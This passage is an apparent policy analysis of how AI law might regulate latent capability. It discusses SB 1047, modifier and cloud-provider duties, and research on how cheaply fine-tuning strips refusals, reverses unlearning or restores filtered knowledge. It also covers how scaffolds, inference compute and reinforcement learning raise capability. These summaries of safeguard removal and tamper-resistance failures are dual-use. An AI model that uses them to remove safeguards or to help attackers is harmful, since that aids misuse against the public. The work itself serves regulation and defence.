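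SB 1047 used training compute to determine which models it covered, and it made latent capability part of the developer's duties. An earlier version was more explicit. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it counted a "hazardous capability" even if it would appear only after fine-tuning or other changes. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that if someone built on Meta's Llama 3, Meta would have to address the safety question.

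Read literally, the bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The start-up's $100,000 chemistry model would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a mistake, since the bill did count unmodified copies as derivatives. The developer's separate duty to test for later modifications would have filled part of the gap.

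The bill limited developers' duties for copies they no longer held. They had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, and to report safety incidents only for those and the original model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as applying to models that developers "directly control", but the duty of reasonable care before release had no such limit. The bill did exclude harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which gave developers some protection when their models added little.

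Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). His objection applies even more strongly to a law that covers only companies spending $1 billion a year.

### Duties on systems, agents and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would keep rules for models and add several other rules to deal with abilities that developers fail to find before release.

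| Where the duties fall | What they might involve | Limits the paper concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of systems built on a model | Testing and safeguards for systems much more capable than the underlying model | Regulators would struggle to find the few important systems among a very large number |
| Companies that develop or deploy AI | Internal review, reporting channels and safety committees, or possibly registration or licensing | Weak against open-weight models and scattered developers; may favor established firms or become a paper exercise |
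| The use of AI agents | Limits on access, identification for each agent and rules for how agents communicate | The field first needs better tests of how agents behave together |
| Cloud providers | Customer checks and automated monitoring for dangerous content or unusual computing patterns | Serious privacy, legal, technical and commercial obstacles |

The case for regulating systems is strongest when a company sells something like a coding agent that is far better at hacking than the model inside it. That company knows what it built and can test it, while the model's developer may never see it. Most products built on AI models, such as language-learning apps, don't add abilities like this, and Goemans and colleagues see little reason to make the companies that sell them follow the same safety practices.

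Cloud providers could use monitoring to detect some misuse that requires heavy inference compute, such as searching large amounts of code for security flaws. But it is unclear whether such misuse would stand out from ordinary use. The paper suggests that a provider might inspect records only when a warning about content coincided with a spike in computing and the customer had no verified legitimate purpose. It also questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

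Critics could say that these ideas are premature and would create a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues reply that governments should prepare alternatives before rules for models have clearly failed. That is a good argument for research and trials, but not yet for making all these duties compulsory.

### Anonymous and foreign modifiers

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, spends $300 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, and uses it to plan an attack. A law for companies with billion-dollar budgets does not cover this person, who would also be unlikely to register as a modifier. The EU's rule probably would not apply either, however much compute the person used, because it covers providers, meaning those who supply a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity.

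Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. If models well behind the frontier became highly dangerous, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" to how the law should regulate them. Strict limits on owning or using such models could threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and would still regulate the largest developers because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own.

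Cloud providers are unlikely to notice the person either. At the same price as before, $300 buys about 3 × 10^20 operations, which one Nvidia H100 chip could complete in about nine days. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, but even the bill's lower threshold for fine-tuning was 100,000 times the compute this person needs.

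Laws have more influence over foreign companies that want customers. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and those outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider instead. Regulators can then hold that company responsible, but it is usually an ordinary business rather than the person they are worried about.

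Williams and colleagues would put more weight on the original developer, though they admit that many of the measures they list would be impractical for open models. The developer can still test modified versions before publishing the weights. Regulating companies therefore still requires estimates of latent capability for open models from developers within a government's reach, and it makes those estimates one of the company's duties.

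Duties on modifiers could still help with people who operate in public, such as a firm that sells models without safeguards. Governments might also intervene through websites that host models, since many people get modified models there. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage these sites to adopt guidance, but leave the question of regulating them to further research.

### The burden on harmless modifiers

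The number of organizations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Most of these customers presumably want a better product for their own field. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs could drive small firms out of the market or lead them to ignore the law, and that regulators would need far more staff to supervise them all.

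The choice of which modifiers to regulate matters more than the cost of each test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people modify regulated models in a year and ten of the results are dangerous. If every modifier had to spend $2,000 on testing, the total would be $200 million, or $20 million for each dangerous model, and the people behind those ten might not comply anyway. If the law covered only the 1,000 who had knowingly altered safeguards, the total would fall to $2 million.

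Some people remove safeguards for good reasons, such as to study how a model might help terrorists. Under the proposal by Williams and colleagues, these people could meet their obligations by keeping the modified model in a restricted environment. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would exempt almost all modifiers.

However, a law that leaves out modifiers may still burden them. If the original developer is responsible for whatever others make, it may protect itself by restricting fine-tuning for everyone or monitoring customers more closely. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption that would ease this pressure. People who remove a model's safeguards would not need to register if the original developer can show that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without them. One thorough test by a large company could then replace thousands of smaller tests.

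## How cheaply fine-tuning restores suppressed abilities

If anyone can undo an open-weight model's safeguards for a few dollars, a regulator can learn very little from how the model behaves on release. The cost depends mainly on which safeguard the developer used. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the relevant knowledge in its weights. Unlearning is further training meant to erase that knowledge from a finished model. Data filtering removes the dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it.

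All three models might give no useful answer when asked how to make a virus spread more easily. They differ once someone who has the weights trains them further.

### Refusals

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing attacks on software flaws. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and did not test a version with the refusals removed.

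The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in 2025 that developers' safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models. These models' hacking skills are also closer to those of closed models than they used to be. In 2026 UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Some models hardly need modifying. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government testers asked it to.

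In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals survive deliberate tampering. They tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, with up to 40 variations of each. To ensure that the modified models were still competent, they counted only versions that had lost no more than 10 percent of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They then scored answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. At least one modification produced a score above 0.74 for every model, including five with extra defenses designed to make safeguards harder to remove.

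Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning has so far mostly failed in the same way as refusal training, although it sounds more permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that unlearning makes models substantially safer at the expense of some beneficial uses, but that developers have struggled to make the effect withstand tampering. An evaluation by Łucki and others, which the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive, concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

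According to the survey, one reason hidden knowledge returns so quickly is that a common unlearning method leaves the model's weights at a point where small changes have large effects on its behavior. A little further training on related material can then move the weights away from that point and bring back the old answers, without the model having to learn the subject again.

Newer methods don't necessarily solve this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a technique that does less damage to a model's other abilities, but reports that full fine-tuning still reverses the unlearning. The developer can then restore most of the effect by applying the same correction again. That would help a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its own service, but it wouldn't help with a model that people have already downloaded.

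Researchers have spent several years trying to make models resist tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during training and teaching the model to withstand them. They often reported that a defense held for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, which are small updates to the model's weights. When other teams tested the defenses, the best held for only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. A developer's own estimate of durability therefore deserves caution until someone motivated to break the defense has tried.

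### What filtering achieved in *Deep Ignorance*

The best evidence for a more durable approach comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose *Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They used all the data for one model, and for others they removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and slightly more in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a separate model to identify and keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

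The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. On the original test, a model could score 46 percent just by choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder format in which a model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

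The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material the filters had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the protections added after training. Filtering therefore protects well against accidental recovery, and better than the alternatives against deliberate attempts.

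Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one complete run of this kind would cost about $50 in computing. They treat 10,000 steps as the point at which the lost performance had returned, while O'Brien and colleagues report resistance up to that point. The disagreement matters little to a lawmaker, because training for twice as long would still cost only about $100. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

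O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good data. The research dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to create, and they suggest that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to obtain. Their view is plausible, but nobody has yet established how good the data would have to be. If a rough collection of public papers were enough, an attacker would spend much less.

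Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation as well in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Based on short runs on the same models, they argue that the measured resistance came from how the weights were represented, not from missing knowledge.

### When the missing data are public

Fine-tuning on easily found data improved Evo 2, a biological model, on the viruses its developers had filtered out of its training data. But there is no version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, so the experiments could not show how much ability the filter had removed.

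Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, compared matching protein models trained with and without proteins from viruses, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Protein models learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and can help predict what a mutation will do. Filtering out viral proteins worked better as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

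Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing for the largest model and about a dollar for one a twentieth of its size. At every size, 1.4 billion tokens were enough, which is less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in the original training. UK AISI's own summary of the work describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

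The $80 excludes the cost of finding suitable sequences, but Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data are public. When the missing data can be downloaded for free, undoing the filtering takes perhaps a day and some technical skill, but filtering could be a serious obstacle when the data are scarce or secret. They therefore suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as to models. Their results give this some support. When they filtered out only some groups of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those groups, and training on the other groups did not make up for the loss.

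It is less clear whether the cost of recovery will become an obstacle for larger models. As model size increased twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the computing needed rose 30- to 80-fold. If that trend continued to 300 billion parameters, recovery would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000, but this is a guess about models a hundred times larger than any in the study. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual tokens from training text also became more effective with scale and withstood adversarial fine-tuning. The two studies' results differ on whether larger models need a growing share of their original training to recover.

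The need for skill is the other barrier, and it may be falling. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it, and language models can now help people remove the safeguards from biological models. A task that is too hard for someone working alone could become easy with a capable coding assistant, even if the model and the data stay the same.

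### What each rule rewards

These findings matter for the law because the choice of test affects which safeguards developers have reason to use. Under a rule based on measured behavior, a model that refuses and a model that never learned the subject get the same low score. Developers already train models to refuse, as customers expect. Filtering the subject out of the training data would add work and might make the model less useful to legitimate researchers, with no legal benefit to the developer. A rule based on latent capability can reward that extra work, as Biden's order did in principle.

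It rewards that effort only if the budget in the law is right. Write c(refusal) for the cost of removing a model's refusals, c(filtering) for the cost of restoring knowledge that its developer filtered out, and B for the budget in the legal test. The law treats the two models differently only when:

c(refusal) ≤ B < c(filtering)

Suppose a developer makes three versions of a language model, each of which would be dangerous with its full knowledge restored. Removing the refusals from one, or reversing the unlearning in another, costs less than $100. Restoring the filtered version costs $50 in computing and $30,000 in data. The results would be as follows:

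| How the developer made the model unhelpful | Tested as supplied | Latent capability, $1,000 budget | Latent capability, $100,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Unlearning | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Data filtering | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A developer can stay outside the law by filtering if the test budget is $1,000, but not if it is $100,000, in which case the developer might decide not to filter. If the data were free, as they largely are for proteins, even the $1,000 test would cover the filtered model. A legislature that wants to encourage filtering therefore has to consider both what criminals can afford and which safeguards it wants developers to use, and the two aims may conflict. A well-funded group could spend $100,000, but a law based on that budget gives developers no credit for a safeguard that would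 stop many less capable people.

A law could cover all three versions but impose lighter duties on a developer whose model's suppressed abilities are more expensive to restore. This would preserve an incentive to filter without treating the filtered model as secure against everyone.

Even under a measured test, more thorough testing could distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it, but only if testers removed the refusals trained into the weights. CAISI left those refusals in place when it measured GLM-5.2.

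There is little sign that developers will provide strong evidence of durability without a legal reason to do so. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the results. In his LessWrong posts, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien reported seeing little about filtering from developers of open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. Companies may be filtering without publishing the details, but without those details regulators can't tell which developers are careful.

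Rules for people who modify models would not fill this gap. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

### What filtering cannot keep out

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contains the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this better than filtering did. Combining the two gave broader protection than either alone, but no defense they tried stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with prompts like these.

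O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Filtering probably works less well for hacking too, because hacking draws on the same programming skill that customers want. A developer could leave out documents about particular attacks, but could hardly leave out code. The incentive to filter may therefore reduce biological and chemical risks much more than the risk of cyberattacks, which are the focus of the June 2026 order.

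### What a restored answer proves

Most of these experiments do not directly measure a model's ability to cause harm. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a modified model could lose, some models gave answers that appeared very harmful but had become too incompetent to offer much practical help. CAISI saw a milder version of this with prompts alone, since jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI's biology test scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

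The filtering studies avoid part of this problem by testing knowledge directly, but their tests are only proxies for danger. Answering biology questions is not the same as carrying out laboratory work. Maiwald and colleagues say that no existing benchmark links better predictions about viral proteins to a given increase in biological risk. Their results show that someone can cheaply recover what a filter removed, but it is unclear whether that is enough to raise the risk meaningfully.

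The largest gap in the evidence concerns model size. Hossain and colleagues ran their main comparison on models of up to 8 billion parameters, with some further tests at 32 and 70 billion. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion and were weak even for that size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Size probably matters little for refusals, since every model in the comparison lost them and the knowledge they withhold stays in the weights at any size. But it could matter a great deal for filtering. A much larger model might cost more to retrain, as the protein results suggest, or it might infer more of the missing knowledge from what else it has learned.

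## How much ability can be added after training

People who adapt a model can recover abilities its developer suppressed or filtered out, and can also make it better at tasks it never did well. If these improvements are small, a law can rely on training compute or on tests of the model as supplied, perhaps with a margin for error. If they are large, both approaches will miss models that someone could make dangerous.

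### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements are hard to compare when they show up on different tests. Ten more points on a mathematics exam may represent much more progress than ten on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement:

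CEG = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute it would have taken to train a model that performs as well without the adaptation as this one does with it.

In one experiment, a small version of GPT-3 generated 100 answers to each math word problem in a set, and a second copy, fine-tuned to evaluate answers, selected the one it rated most likely to be right. Together they outperformed the full-size GPT-3, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 26. Fine-tuning the second copy took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each final answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

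Davidson and colleagues used published results to make similar estimates for other techniques. Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 and some had one above 20, and they usually needed little extra training.

| Technique | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 on some tasks, none on others | 0.1% | Unchanged |
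| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained judge | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
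| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, and some probably overstate the gains. The largest model in the step-by-step comparison was trained too little for its size, which made the technique look better than it was. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute does little for a particular task. Nobody knew how the gains combine, though Davidson and colleagues suspected that two techniques with a CEG of 10 each would have a combined CEG much lower than 100.

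### Later measurements

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies the same measure to the first models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

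These estimates are rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI also compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if the total is 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2.

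A factor of 10 is large compared with the gaps between legal thresholds. If someone could achieve it on a dangerous task, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform it as well as one trained with 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws. Developers now rely more on later training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later training of a smaller model.

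Determining what a model could do before adaptation has since become harder. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports that models often reason even when asked only for the final answer, so their "before" score already includes part of the gain. For about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model appeared to gain more from being told to reason. A small measured gain may therefore mean that the developer has already built the technique into the model. That helps a regulator who tests models as supplied, because the score then includes the gain, but the score doesn't measure what techniques invented later could add.

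*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes an attempt to project how much techniques applied after training might add. It mainly concludes that the data were insufficient. It recommends experiments that study how techniques combine and that use tests of dangerous abilities instead of an "average task". Researchers have since run many such tests, at least for hacking.

### Spending more on each answer

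Goemans and colleagues divide the gains that don't come from the base model into three kinds. "Inference gain" comes from using more computation to produce answers, "systems gain" from tools, scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning, and "asset gain" from restricted data, equipment or expertise.

Goemans and colleagues cite evidence of inference gain from a technique in which a model repeatedly combines its own attempts at a problem. With this technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

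UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) provides more direct evidence about hacking. The institute gave models different token budgets and estimated the longest task each could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Around 8 percent of the hacking tasks went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

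The gain from extra computation depends on the task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI found that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent.

It also found that newer models gain more than older ones from the same extra tokens. A regulator therefore can't measure the gain once and add it to every model's score. Someone who spends a large budget on an old model may gain much less than the latest results suggest.

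### Building a system around the model

Goemans and colleagues note that ordinary tools and prompting methods are now so common that they rarely change how dangerous a model is. A few systems add much more ability. Their examples include Google's Big Sleep, tools that outside groups have built for finding software flaws, and a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Once someone publishes the design of a good scaffold, others can copy it at almost no cost.

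In an early comparison, Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on a set of programming problems when it ran inside software that let it test its code and explore alternatives. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. But the software made GPT-3.5 do about 80 times as much computation per problem, so the gain came from extra inference compute as well as from the software's design.

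Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested what someone could achieve with a small budget and no help from a stronger model. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that was well behind the frontier, and tried five kinds of change:

- letting the model make more attempts at each task
- allowing it more steps within an attempt
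- having it rewrite its own prompt after failing
- fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts
- having it redesign the workflow of its scaffold

Researchers raised the model's score by more than 40 percent on hacking problems from a competition for high-school students, using eight hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, that computing costs about $12, and it is less than a two-millionth of the fine-tuning threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The result shows that a modifier can improve a model substantially with far too little compute to reach any proposed threshold. The problems were easy by professional standards, however, so it doesn't show that $12 can produce a model capable of dangerous hacking.

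CEG can't measure some systems gains. In 2023 researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to the web and to laboratory equipment. Given a short request to synthesize ibuprofen, the system could look up a method, write code for the laboratory robots and produce instructions for human helpers. A language model without equipment can't carry out a synthesis however long its developer trains it, so there is no value of C′ to put in the formula.

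### Adding restricted data or expertise

Governments and some companies have information that a model's developer could not have used in testing, such as undisclosed software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues say it is hard to know how much this information would add to a model's abilities, but they suggest the gains could be large. They cite Davidson and colleagues for evidence that specialized data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

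That evidence is weak. The closest match in the earlier paper is an estimate of 1,700 for fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers, measured on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues got it by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and said that some of the resulting estimates seemed implausibly high. A direct comparison supports a figure of more than 67. The fine-tuning also used about 10 percent as much compute as the original training, and scientific papers are a poor guide to what classified material would add.

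It is unclear how much of an asset gain to attribute to the model, as with a textbook added to a prompt, because a list of secret software flaws is dangerous even without a model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues excluded outside information from their experiments for this reason. A law aimed at criminals or small groups can probably leave most asset gains out of its definition of latent capability, because so few people hold the assets.

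### What distillation adds

Distillation can bring a small model much closer to a large one in ability. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters whose developers fine-tuned it on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10. Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so it can't improve the best one.

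Small sets of well-chosen examples can also help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) let models of 7 to 8 billion parameters try mathematics problems 256 times each to find the problems at the edge of each model's ability. They then fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems and applied reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the models could solve 9.8 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions produced no such gain.

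The choice of fine-tuning examples matters even without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that fine-tuning on examples selected for how a model responds to extra computation gave higher accuracy at every inference budget than fine-tuning on random examples or on ones the model could already solve. A rule based only on the amount of compute or the number of examples used in fine-tuning would not account for this difference.

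### Whether reinforcement learning adds skill

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Much of the argument concerns what happens when a model gets many attempts at the same problem. If it has a probability p of succeeding each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 50 percent, the model will seem much more capable on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, even though it could already solve the problem before training.

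*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the original models usually produced at least one sound line of reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas distillation could add them.

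The way this training works helps explain why. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The training then reinforces each attempt according to how far its reward r exceeds the group's average:

advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

In practice, a small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, r and the average are both 0, so the advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. To get past this, Cai and colleagues used a stronger model's solutions. After seeing a few, the model began to occasionally solve problems it had always failed, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes.

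*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from a small number of word choices. The training had raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the original model write most of each answer, substituting the trained model's first choice of word or word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4 percent of the text but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. Someone without the trained model could do the same, but the later substitutions added more, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit.

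Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if the training builds up in stages. *h1* (2025) describes a model that trained on progressively longer problems and beat the original even when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), staged training led to a perfect score on one family of test problems.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that training makes a model better at simple steps until it can combine them into solutions it could not previously reach. If a task has eight steps and a model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, it will complete the whole task less than 2 percent of the time. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will complete the task about 66 percent of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. According to *When Is Compositional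 Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), it is still unclear how far models can learn entirely new skills this way.

Most of these experiments used small models and narrow tasks, so they don't show what larger training runs can do. In practice, a regulator needs to know how many attempts a person can make. An attacker who can automatically check 256 attempts may succeed with the original model, but one who gets a single attempt may need the trained version to do harm.

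### The base model as a limit

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive gains from building systems around models involved models already at or near the frontier. Big Sleep is one example. If adaptation can't do much for a weak model, the base model remains the main limit on ability, and a law aimed at the most capable base models will cover most of the danger.

Controlled experiments give this objection some support. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on human chess games, fine-tuned them and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They could predict a model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning from how well it had predicted human players' moves beforehand. Models trained on more games also improved faster, and a similar pattern appeared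 in mathematics. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the models had almost never produced before, but it sometimes reinforced wrong moves too.

UK AISI also found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Davidson and colleagues had earlier reported that larger models usually gained more from step-by-step reasoning, and that the smallest tool-using models struggled to learn their tools. If these patterns hold for dangerous tasks, a CEG measured on a leading model will overstate how much ability someone could add to a weak one.

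Goemans and colleagues reply that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the best results still come from frontier models. They call this a rising floor. A group that could never obtain the best closed model might do enough damage with an adapted open one.

The level of ability achievable with a given amount of training compute does seem to be rising, though estimates of the speed differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, suggests a halving time of about two months for matching a level of ability that earlier models had already reached. If compute requirements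 fall threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in about two years, or in about seven months if they fall sixtyfold a year.

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson expect the returns to extra compute to shrink, so that models built with modest resources perform almost as well as the best ones (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). Caputo warns that if progress depends less on the first stage of training, many more companies may produce leading models, and regulators will no longer be able to watch just a few.

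The reply is convincing about who could become dangerous, but better base models would raise the minimum level of capability even if nobody adapted them. A regulator could respond by lowering a compute threshold or by testing each new model as supplied. Latent capability matters most for models just below the danger level, because adaptation could push them past it, so a law has good reason to cover models somewhat behind the frontier.

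### Which gains carry over to real harm

Benchmarks probably exaggerate how useful these techniques are in general. Epoch AI points out that test designers favor problems with clear, easily checked answers, and reasoning models improve most on such problems. Whether a gain carries over to the harms specified in laws therefore depends partly on how easily an attacker could check the model's work.

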